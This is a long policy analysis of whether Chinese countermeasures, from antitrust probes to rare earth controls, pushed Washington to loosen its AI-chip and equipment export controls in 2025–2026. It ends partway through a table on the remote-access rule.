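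China can also apply pressure by delaying merger approvals. Synopsys agreed in January 2024 to buy the engineering software maker Ansys for $35 billion, and by June 2025 it needed only approval from the Chinese antitrust regulator. Press reports that month said the regulator had postponed its decision after Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China. BIS lifted the restriction on 2 July, and the regulator approved the purchase, with conditions, on 14 July.

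That sequence is consistent with China approving the merger as a reward for the American retreat. But the magnet shortage explains the retreat better than the merger delay does, and nobody publicly named the merger as part of that exchange. Regulators don't have to give a reason for this kind of delay, so outsiders can rarely distinguish a deliberate one from a slow review.

### How much revenue was at stake

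The sums at risk were mostly too small, or belonged to the wrong companies, to produce strong pressure on Washington.

Micron had the most to lose early on. China told operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms networks, to stop buying its products, and the company estimated in June 2023 that a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk. But Micron was a poor target if Beijing wanted a company to argue for looser controls. The American restrictions on equipment for memory chip factories also hold back Micron's Chinese competitors, so it had less reason than most companies to want them lifted. Targeting Micron was safer for Chinese buyers, because they could turn to Samsung and SK Hynix.

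Among the analog chip makers, the types of chip under investigation brought in 11.4% of revenue at Texas Instruments, 10.2% at onsemi and 7.8% at Analog Devices, according to Bernstein estimates reported by Chen of the Taiwanese news site cnyes. Only sales in China were exposed, and China accounted for about 20% of total revenue at Texas Instruments and onsemi. If the investigated chips made up the same share of sales in China as elsewhere, about 2% of revenue was at stake at each of those two companies. Bernstein itself put the likely damage at no more than a low single-digit percentage.

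Nvidia is far larger, but China had already closed most of the market that the probe could threaten. Washington licensed sales of the H20 in August 2025 and of the H200 in February 2026, and the Chinese government restricted both. In Nvidia's most recent quarter as of August 2026, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue, and Nvidia assumed no Chinese revenue from data centre computing in its forecast for the following quarter. The probe could still hurt Nvidia, which sold gaming and workstation chips in China and had a networking business there that could face restrictions.

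Qualcomm was probably the best target. It tells investors that it earns a significant portion of its revenue from Chinese phone makers. But the regulator opened its case against Qualcomm only three weeks before the Busan meeting, which left the company little time to influence Washington.

The theory next requires US firms to lobby Washington, and the evidence for this step is the thinnest. No known appeal to Washington cites a Chinese probe, whereas carmakers openly pressed officials there over magnets. Nvidia clearly has influence. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Commerce Department investigators had to stop examining a suspected smuggler of Nvidia's chips after the company intervened. But that inquiry had no known connection to the Chinese antitrust case, and Nvidia would have lobbied to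 sell more chips in China even without the case.

### Washington's rules after each action

Washington continued to tighten its controls after these actions. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, called the Micron ban economic coercion and said the United States would not tolerate it. Five months later BIS widened its chip controls. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule about five weeks after China opened the Nvidia case. The affiliates rule came 16 days after China opened the two cases of September 2025.

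BIS suspended the affiliates rule in November as part of the same deal in which China promised to end the probes. But China paused its October rare earth controls in exchange for that suspension. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) also describes this exchange. Neither government's account lists an American concession in return for ending the probes.

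The probes may still have been useful to Beijing, though only the negotiators could confirm that. If American negotiators wanted Chinese concessions to show at home, Beijing could have closed a few cases instead of making a larger concession, such as ending the April 2025 rare earth licensing.

A tariff decision in December 2025 is a better candidate for an American concession. Washington concluded the trade investigation of Chinese chips that the Han Kun lawyers had mentioned, but put off any new tariffs for at least 18 months. Wallstreetcn's *The United States has ended the previous government's investigation into chip trade* (2025) relays Bloomberg's view that the delay was meant to strengthen the truce. The decision came ten days after China's probe of US chip policy was due to finish, so Beijing could present the decision as a success. But a wish to protect the truce explains the decision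 equally well, and every export control stayed unchanged.

### What happened to the promise to end the probes

SupplyChainBrain reported that the promise the White House announced on 1 November 2025 covered the Nvidia and Qualcomm cases. In its account of the talks, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) mentioned a consensus on handling the cases of individual companies, but did not name the companies or promise to close the cases. The promise, as the White House worded it, did not cover the Micron ban, because China had finished that investigation in 2023.

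No formal closure of any of the four investigations has come to light. The evidence for each is uneven:

- **Nvidia.** In August 2026 the company still warned investors that the regulator could impose fines or restrict its business. Companies often leave old warnings in their filings, but Nvidia would have had good reason to mention that the case was over.
- **Qualcomm.** The legal section of its July 2026 filing does not mention the Autotalks case. That section covers only selected proceedings, so the omission does not establish that China dropped it.
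- **Analog chips.** The ministry continued to take evidence until 28 November 2025, four weeks after the White House announcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation*. The US government's International Trade Administration expected a final ruling on 13 September 2026, and the ministry could extend the case by six months.
- **US chip policy.** The review was to last three months, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025), which would have ended it in December 2025.

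Twelve days after opening the chip case, China opened a dumping investigation of American and Mexican pecans. It made a preliminary finding in August 2026, began collecting deposits from importers, and then publicly extended the case to March 2027, as MLex's *China extends dumping probe into US, Mexican pecans to March 2027* (2026) reports. China is not known to have taken any of these steps in the chip case. The ministry may have stopped work on the chip case without closing it, which would honour the promise in practice and leave the case easy to revive.

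China opened two more investigations on similar issues on 27 March 2026, both into American trade barriers. Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026) lists restrictions and bans on high-tech exports to China among the practices they cover. According to AsiaOne's *China extends two trade barrier probes into US till December 27* (2026), the ministry extended both in late September, days after a new round of trade talks. It cited the complexity of the cases. The new deadline falls two weeks before the truce expires, so Beijing could have a formal finding against US export controls ready for the next negotiation.

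### The lists of June 2026

China has also used its blacklists as bargaining chips. Morrison Foerster reported that, as part of the Busan truce, China removed the 15 American entities it had added to its export-control list in March 2025 and suspended for a year the restrictions on the 16 it had added in April.

On 22 June 2026, China placed ten more American companies on its export-control list and barred 46 from government procurement, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*. It was responding to the Pentagon, which had just put leading Chinese technology companies on its list of firms it links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon list chiefly affects military contracts and does not itself restrict exports, so the procurement ban was a similar measure.

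The export restrictions went further, forbidding anyone in any country to supply the ten companies with dual-use goods of Chinese origin. Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American efforts to replace Chinese rare earths. Beijing may therefore have wanted to slow a competing supply chain as well as retaliate for the Pentagon's decision. In that case, it would have a reason to keep the restrictions even if Washington offered to shorten its own list.

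Neither government is known to have withdrawn its June listings, and the dispute did not end the truce. The prospect of retaliation did not stop the Pentagon from acting within weeks of a Beijing summit where Trump and Xi had reaffirmed the truce.

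## Whether the core controls on AI chips and equipment held

The rules that Washington suspended or withdrew in 2025 concerned subsidiaries and design software. Washington kept its controls on chipmaking machines and memory, so people who think China's countermeasures failed are right about those. It also kept the licence requirement for AI chips, but in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip more than three times as powerful as the rule's limit. China's mineral controls may have contributed to an earlier concession on a weaker chip, the H20. Nvidia's lobbying and a new American theory of how to compete with Huawei explain the H200 decision better than the mineral controls do.

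### The "core held" argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The controls that matter most are the core controls on advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment, because they limit both the computing power China can buy and the chips it can make.
2. Those controls are still in force.
3. Whatever Washington gave up was new, like the affiliates rule, or marginal, like the curb on design software.

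If all three are true, Chinese pressure changed only the edges of American policy.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note written just after the H20 decision of July 2025, similarly distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's chip and AI development, from "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining. It classifies the equipment rules as foundational and the design software curb as transactional.

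The core controls here are those in the packages of 2022, 2023 and 2024, which all predate the bargaining of 2025. Defining them by date avoids the circularity of calling a control transactional only after Washington has traded it away. This definition includes the controls on the H200 but excludes the affiliates rule and the software curb. The H20 is harder to classify because Nvidia designed it to stay below the limits and BIS restricted it only in April 2025.

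### The controls in December 2026

The table shows where each control stood in early December 2026, along with two bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the generation after that. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are an older type.

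| Technology | Control | Sales to China | Bill in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class AI chips | Licence required, refusal presumed | No approvals known | AI Overwatch Act: ban for at least 18 months |
| H200-class AI chips | Licence required, case-by-case review since January 2026 | Many approved, far fewer delivered | AI Overwatch Act: 30 days for Congress to block a licence |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence required since December 2024 | No loosening known | None known |
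| EUV lithography machines | Dutch licence required | None, because the Dutch government has never granted a licence | None needed to stop sales |
| Advanced DUV lithography machines | Dutch licence required | Some sales and servicing continue | MATCH Act: tighter limits on both |
| Other advanced chipmaking equipment | US licence required | No loosening known | MATCH Act: pressure on allies to match US rules |

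The record on equipment supports the "core held" argument. China's countermeasures are not known to have led Washington to repeal, suspend or relax any equipment rule. The rules have gaps. Rhodium Group noted in 2025 that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, relied on to make advanced chips. But Washington had not closed that gap before the bargaining began, so the gap was not a concession.

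The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory also held, but it covers memory sold on its own, not memory already packaged with a processor. Every H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a licence to export the chip to China also lets in the memory, although a Chinese chipmaker could not easily reuse it.

The licence requirement for AI chips has a firmer legal basis than it had a year earlier. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that BIS issued in November 2026 restored the country-based licence requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced, and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The argument that the core controls held is weakest on how BIS uses the licence requirement.

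### How the chips compare with the limit

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The main limit is 4,800, but a lower tier in the 2023 rule starts at 2,400 for chips above a certain performance density, which explains why Nvidia kept the H20 just below 2,400.

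These figures follow from the manufacturers' published specifications:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 7.5 | about 8 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but over four fifths of its memory bandwidth. Rhodium Group explains that this made it a poor chip for training large AI models but ideal for inference, which means running trained models. Because a limit on processing power still left the H20 well suited to inference, critics wanted Washington to restrict it, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model in early 2025 and needed chips to run it for many users.

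### The H20 from April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025, BIS restricted exports of the H20 and chips of equivalent performance through an "is informed" letter to Nvidia. It used the same instrument for design software six weeks later. The H20 letter came five days after China began its rare earth licensing and on the same day that Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. By late July, BIS had still not turned the letter into a published rule.

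On 10 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. BIS approved sales in August, in return for 15% of the proceeds.

As with design software, whether the United States gave anything up depends on the starting date. It gave up nothing compared with March 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence or a fee, but compared with May it gave up a control that officials had justified on security grounds.

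### Whether magnets paid for the H20

The best evidence that China's leverage worked is Commerce Secretary Lutnick's suggestion in July that the H20 decision was a concession in return for rare earth magnets. Administration officials also said, for the first time, that they had always meant to bargain with the April restriction. Rhodium Group, which reports both statements, regards the reversal as an implicit acknowledgement that China's leverage, from mineral licences to antitrust probes, was effective.

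Other evidence from the time contradicts Lutnick. Rhodium Group points out that Treasury Secretary Bessent told senators shortly after the London talks that Washington would not trade chips for rare earths. Before those talks, the White House had ruled out concessions on Nvidia's most advanced chips, although the H20 was not one of them. The order of events also gives Lutnick's account little support, because both sides had begun to deliver on the London deal before Nvidia got its assurances. Magnet shipments to the United States had recovered strongly in June, and BIS had withdrawn the software letters on 2 July.

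Lutnick's statement that the United States had received magnets for the H20 made the decision look better, because critics were accusing the administration of giving the chip away. His statement was therefore not an admission against interest, as a cabinet member's claim to have traded away a security control ordinarily would be. No Chinese statement is known to confirm the exchange.

Nvidia's lobbying is a simpler explanation. Huang met the president four days before the announcement, and Rhodium Group describes Nvidia as moving from the main target of US technology controls to the main influence on them. Nvidia had wanted to sell to China all along, regardless of magnet supplies, whereas carmakers lobbied because of Chinese pressure.

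The administration also had a strategic argument for the sale. Under Biden, Washington fixed a limit on chip performance and expected the gap with China to widen as American chips improved, an approach Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place". Under the alternative, a "sliding scale", the limit rises as Chinese chips improve. Its supporters argue that once Huawei can match a restricted American chip, the restriction gives Huawei the whole Chinese market and the revenue to improve its products. Selling a slightly better American chip would instead keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, CUDA, which is easier to use than Huawei's equivalent. Lutnick said the aim was to get them "addicted to the American AI stack".

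If officials believed this, they did not regard H20 sales as a concession. Rhodium Group doubted the plan would work. It pointed out that Huawei could not meet China's demand for computing power, so some H20s would add to the total supply instead of taking customers from Huawei. Chinese companies also had reason to keep investing in Huawei's chips in case Washington changed its mind again.

Later events suggest that the theory was more than an excuse. In July 2025, Rhodium Group inferred from it that Washington might gradually approve better chips while keeping its equipment controls, because those controls slow Huawei down, and Washington went on to do both. But the theory does not explain why the same administration had restricted the H20 in April. The administration changed its mind within three months, and both Huang's access to Trump and the magnet shortage fit that timing.

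The magnet shortage probably made Washington more willing to relax the H20 restriction, but there is little evidence that it did so in exchange for magnets. Nvidia would have pressed for the same decision without the shortage. The H20 decision is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese success than the suspension of the affiliates rule, because in that case both governments announced their suspensions together.

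### The H200 decision

In December 2025, after the Busan summit, Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 had never been legal to sell in China without a licence, so he was loosening a core control, not just undoing a recent restriction.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. The rule covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualified, as did AMD's MI325X by a narrow margin, but Blackwell chips remained well outside these limits. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main conditions: exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers, buyers must have compliance and screening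 procedures, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States.

The US government again took a share, this time through a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the arrangement routed the chips through the United States on their way to China so that the tariff would apply. A levy on exports would have raised a legal question because the US Constitution forbids export taxes.

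Sources disagree about who made the deal. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, refers to a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, but also says the January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement between Huang and Trump. Huang argued on commercial and strategic grounds that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

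The second account fits the other evidence better. Neither government's summary of the Busan deal includes AI chips, although both describe smaller concessions, such as port fees, in some detail. Trump may have wanted to reward Beijing for a successful summit, and the truce removed a reason to refuse. Still, showing Chinese compellence would require some evidence that Beijing asked for the H200, and Beijing's later conduct makes it doubtful that it did.

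### From approval to delivery

The licences allowed large sales of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list 150,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, counting their subsidiaries. They also list 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

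Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to the Chinese military, together account for 31% of the approved chips. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. He described the chips as sent to China, but the records mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped".

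In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. By mid-July more buyers had licences, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that month that there had been "very few" deliveries.

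By then the obstacle was China's own import licences for the chips, which it granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 each.

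By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so in legal terms the chips had already passed US export controls and were held back only by the lack of Chinese import approval.

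On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October, after very small sales in the previous quarter. If that revenue covered all of the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have sold for only $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

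Nvidia's announcement did not explain the halt. BIS had released its November rule the day before. Beijing's import limits and political pressure in Washington are both plausible reasons.

### Why Beijing held back

Beijing twice discouraged imports of chips that Washington had decided to allow, which would be surprising if it had used its mineral controls to obtain them. It raised security concerns about the H20 in July 2025, the month Nvidia announced the reversal, and it restricted imports of the H200 after Trump approved it. Its stated goal of reducing dependence on American technology explains this well. China's planning agency had already issued energy efficiency rules in 2024 that barred companies from installing the H20, although it may not have enforced them.

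This counts against the idea that Beijing had bargained for the chips, but does not rule it out. Chinese officials may have wanted the option of buying American chips without wanting large numbers of them. With licences available, they could let a few leading companies buy the chips and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. The requirement to keep most H200s abroad is consistent with this, since Chinese companies could still use them in foreign data centres.

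Refusing chips may also have helped Beijing get better ones. Rhodium Group had warned that a sliding scale would reward China for promoting domestic chips, because each improvement in them would give Washington a reason to relax its limits further. China discouraged purchases of the H20, and within five months Trump offered it the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power. If the refusal influenced him, it was a form of Chinese pressure, but it worked through Nvidia's lost sales and the fear of Huawei rather than through mineral controls. This explanation is conjecture, because no official is known to have described the H200 decision as a response to China's rejection of the H20.

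### The objection from erosion

Critics of the "core held" argument say that the text of a rule is a poor guide to its effect, since a limit of 4,800 means little if BIS approves chips rated at 15,800. The chip controls had worked mainly through the presumption of denial, which BIS removed for a class of chips in January 2026. For sellers who could meet the conditions, the level above which BIS would almost certainly refuse a license rose from 4,800 to 21,000.

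The approved quantities were also large. If all 879,000 chips had been H200s, they would have had as much processing power as about 5.9 million H20s.

Washington went from denying China the previous generation of Nvidia chips in 2022 to allowing it in 2025. When the first controls came out, Nvidia was moving from its A100 chip to the H100, and Washington blocked both. When Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, Nvidia's newest chips were the Blackwell generation. Defenders of the policy can argue that a fixed limit gets stricter as the best chips improve, so raising it need not narrow the gap between the two countries, but the comparison with 2022 doesn't support them.

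The small number of deliveries is also weak evidence that the core controls held. It limits the effect of the American decision on China's computing power, but for most of 2026 Beijing was the one restricting deliveries. If China had opened its market in the spring, the American licences would have allowed hundreds of thousands of chips in.

Some evidence suggests that BIS wanted the sales to go ahead quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that export controls should change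 as technology does, while still protecting national security.

The objection that the controls have eroded therefore holds for AI chips. The core controls are still in force for Blackwell-class chips, memory and equipment, but for H200-class chips only the requirement to apply for a licence remains.

### The reply: an American choice

The objection shows that Washington loosened a core control, but not that China made it do so. A government can relax its own rules because a company persuades it to or because it has changed its mind about their purpose, and there is good evidence of both with the H200. The 15% share and the 25% tariff also suggest that Washington was not yielding to a threat, since setting a price for the chips and imposing conditions on buyers is more typical of a seller. This is only supporting evidence, because a reluctant government could also charge for what it gives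 up.

The equipment rules are a better test of China's leverage. China wants above all to make its own advanced chips, and equipment controls are the main American obstacle. If China's mineral controls had been powerful enough to reverse a core control, Beijing would have had every reason to use them to get these rules lifted. Washington relaxed its policy on finished chips, which Beijing then declined to buy in large numbers, but kept the equipment rules.

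Lobbying alone cannot explain this difference, because equipment makers also wanted to sell more in China and had long argued that the controls were helping Chinese competitors such as Naura and AMEC. But the administration favoured Nvidia's case over theirs because it expected chip sales to take customers from Huawei, and machine sales to help Huawei's suppliers make more chips. Nvidia also benefited from the equipment controls, because they limited how many chips those suppliers could make.

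The unchanged text of the US equipment rules is only limited evidence about China's leverage. Beijing may have tried to bargain for equipment and been refused in private, or it may have saved the demand for a later negotiation. In either case, its mineral controls had not yet changed this part of US policy, but they might still do so. China's leverage may also have discouraged Washington from tightening the equipment rules, which would leave the existing text unchanged.

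### Congress tries to fix the limits in law

The H200 decision angered China hawks in both parties, and some members of Congress tried to remove the president's power to make such decisions. An earlier attempt had failed in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had championed the act, later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him.

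In July 2026 supporters added three new measures to the Senate's version of the next defence bill. One was Banks's AI Overwatch Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing protested that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The protest did not stop the measures, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

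Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The three measures would work as follows:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad.
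- **The Chip Security Act** would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad, to make smuggling harder.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The MATCH Act deals with the servicing gap that Chinese officials warned Japan in 2024 not to close. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (October 2026) reported that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Negotiators later replaced the complete ban on servicing with a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted tools.

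Known opposition to the bill comes mostly from allies. The Dutch government is resisting limits on immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, and on support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. No public evidence links the softer terms to a Chinese threat.

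A senior European official quoted in the same report said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative. This position also helps the administration with Beijing, because it can keep the truce while legislators tighten the controls. But Beijing may not accept the distinction, and could treat a new law as an American breach when the truce comes up for renewal in January.

The bills would also limit what a president could offer China in negotiations. BIS can replace a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in a single rule, as it did for the H200, but only Congress could lift a statutory ban before it expired. If the bills pass in their December form, Trump could not offer Xi Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. He could still offer more H200s, unless Congress objected within the 30 days allowed.

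## Rules Washington held back and the rule it issued in November 2026

The core controls survived, but China's leverage may still have kept Washington from writing new ones. Successful threats leave little evidence, though two press reports, from July 2025 and February 2026, describe American officials holding back measures to protect trade talks and summits. Almost none of the measures they name are chip controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS issued a major new chip rule despite the truce.

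### The freeze of summer 2025

In late July 2025, on the day American and Chinese negotiators began a new round of talks in Stockholm, the Financial Times reported that BIS had instructions to avoid tough moves against China. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal*, a Reuters summary of the story, attributes the report to current and former officials. It says BIS received the instructions because the administration did not want to disrupt the talks and Trump wanted to meet Xi that year. Reuters could not immediately verify the account.

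BIS had reportedly received the instructions "in recent months", probably after China began its rare earth licensing in April. The affiliates rule seems to have been delayed. Officials were already debating in June how to time the draft around the London talks, but BIS didn't issue it until the end of September. If the freeze caused the delay, China gained about three months in which subsidiaries of listed firms could keep buying.

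The freeze ended in September, when BIS added 23 Chinese entities to the Entity List, a little over two weeks before it issued the affiliates rule.

### What Washington shelved before the Beijing summit

A Reuters report of February 2026, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, is more specific. According to its unnamed sources, the administration had shelved several measures ahead of Trump's planned visit to Beijing:

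- a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States;
- a ban on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile;
- restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres;
- a ban on American sales of routers made by TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese firm in 2024;
- a ban on American sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses.

These measures would have limited what companies with Chinese ties could sell in the United States, to keep Beijing from exploiting American data or sabotaging infrastructure. None of them is an export control. The list is good evidence that the administration would set security measures aside to protect the truce, but it does not show that the administration dropped a chip rule.

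The evidence that Washington held back the listed measures is fairly strong, because they already existed as proposals and people familiar with them described the decision to hold them back. Two sources said that after the Busan truce the leadership told the Commerce Department office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The department removed the office's head in January. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers accused the White House of sidelining officials who worked on Chinese technology "to avoid confronting Beijing".

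Even here, Chinese pressure may be only part of the explanation. According to two of the sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025, before the truce, because he wanted approval from the White House and Lutnick. TP-Link had also suggested ways to address the security concerns, which made milder rules for its routers possible. The administration had paused the measures without abandoning them, and one source said the office's new head might revive some if relations worsened after the summit.

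### Chip rules by quarter

If China's leverage deterred chip controls, new ones should have become rarer after April 2025. The table lists the main American actions on chips and Chinese buyers.

| Quarter | New restrictions | Loosened, withdrawn or paused |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Q1–Q3 | No major package | None |
| 2023, Q4 | Wider limits on chips and equipment | None |
| 2024, Q1–Q3 | No major package | None |
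| 2024, Q4 | Equipment, chipmaking software and high-bandwidth memory | None |
| 2025, Q1 | AI Diffusion Rule; foundry rule | None |
| 2025, Q2 | Letters on the H20 and on design software | AI Diffusion Rule not enforced |
| 2025, Q3 | Affiliates rule | Software letters withdrawn; H20 sales approved |
| 2025, Q4 | None known | Affiliates rule suspended |
| 2026, Q1 | None known | Case-by-case review for the H200 |
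| 2026, Q2–Q3 | Guidance on Chinese companies' operations abroad | None known |
| 2026, Q4 | Remote-access rule | Suspension of the affiliates rule extended |

The 2026 guidance closed a gap that Washington itself had opened. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule let exporters ship advanced chips without a licence to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, BIS said it would enforce the licence requirement for those companies wherever they were, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. It did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had. The truce therefore did not stop every new restriction on chips.

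The intervals between new rules are poor evidence of deterrence. Thirteen and a half months passed between the packages of October 2023 and December 2024, when China's mineral curbs were doing little harm. The interval between the affiliates rule and the remote-access rule was almost exactly as long. This second interval is longer if we count only rules on the chips themselves, because BIS published none that tightened controls between January 2025 and November 2026.

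The change of direction is more informative. In the six months from October 2025, the main BIS actions loosened or paused restrictions. That is consistent with a freeze, but also with an administration that had come to favor selling chips to China.

BIS added 13 Chinese chip companies to the Entity List in October 2023, 140 names in December 2024, 42 Chinese names in March 2025 and 23 in September 2025. These are not all of its listings, but no comparable batch of Chinese additions is known from the fourteen months that followed. Deliberate restraint explains that pause better than the theory that selling chips keeps customers away from Huawei, since BIS lists companies for many reasons unrelated to chips.

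### Rare earths or summits

Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US trade representative, attributed the restraint to China's leverage over rare earths and its willingness to use it. "It ties the president's hands", she told Reuters in February 2026. She said Beijing had made clear that "stabilization" meant no more export controls, and that she did not expect new ones before Trump's visit.

The rival explanation is that Trump wanted summits and Chinese purchases, and would have avoided a quarrel even if China had no rare earths. The Financial Times reported that the planned meeting with Xi was one motive for the freeze. Trump also lifted the ban on sales to ZTE at Xi's request in 2018, long before the magnet shortage.

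The order of events in early 2025 supports Cutler's explanation. The Trump administration was still tightening controls in March and early April, with its Entity List additions and the H20 letter. The reports of restraint came later, when factories were running short of magnets. Trump presumably already wanted soybean sales in March, so that wish alone does not explain the change.

The two motives are also hard to separate, because rare earths were among the things Trump wanted from the meetings. At Busan he obtained a pause in China's October controls along with promises to buy soybeans, so China's leverage can work through a summit. But neither motive fully constrained the president. In November 2026 China still had its rare earth licensing, the truce was two months from expiring, and Trump was about to meet Xi and ask for more farm purchases. Both motives gave Washington reason to wait,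 but it issued the rule anyway.

### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese company with chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

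The remote-access rule deals with this by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.

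BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the rating it uses for individual chips. Dividing the threshold by a chip's rating gives the number of chips a data centre can provide to these customers before the control applies:

| Chip | Rating | Calculation | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
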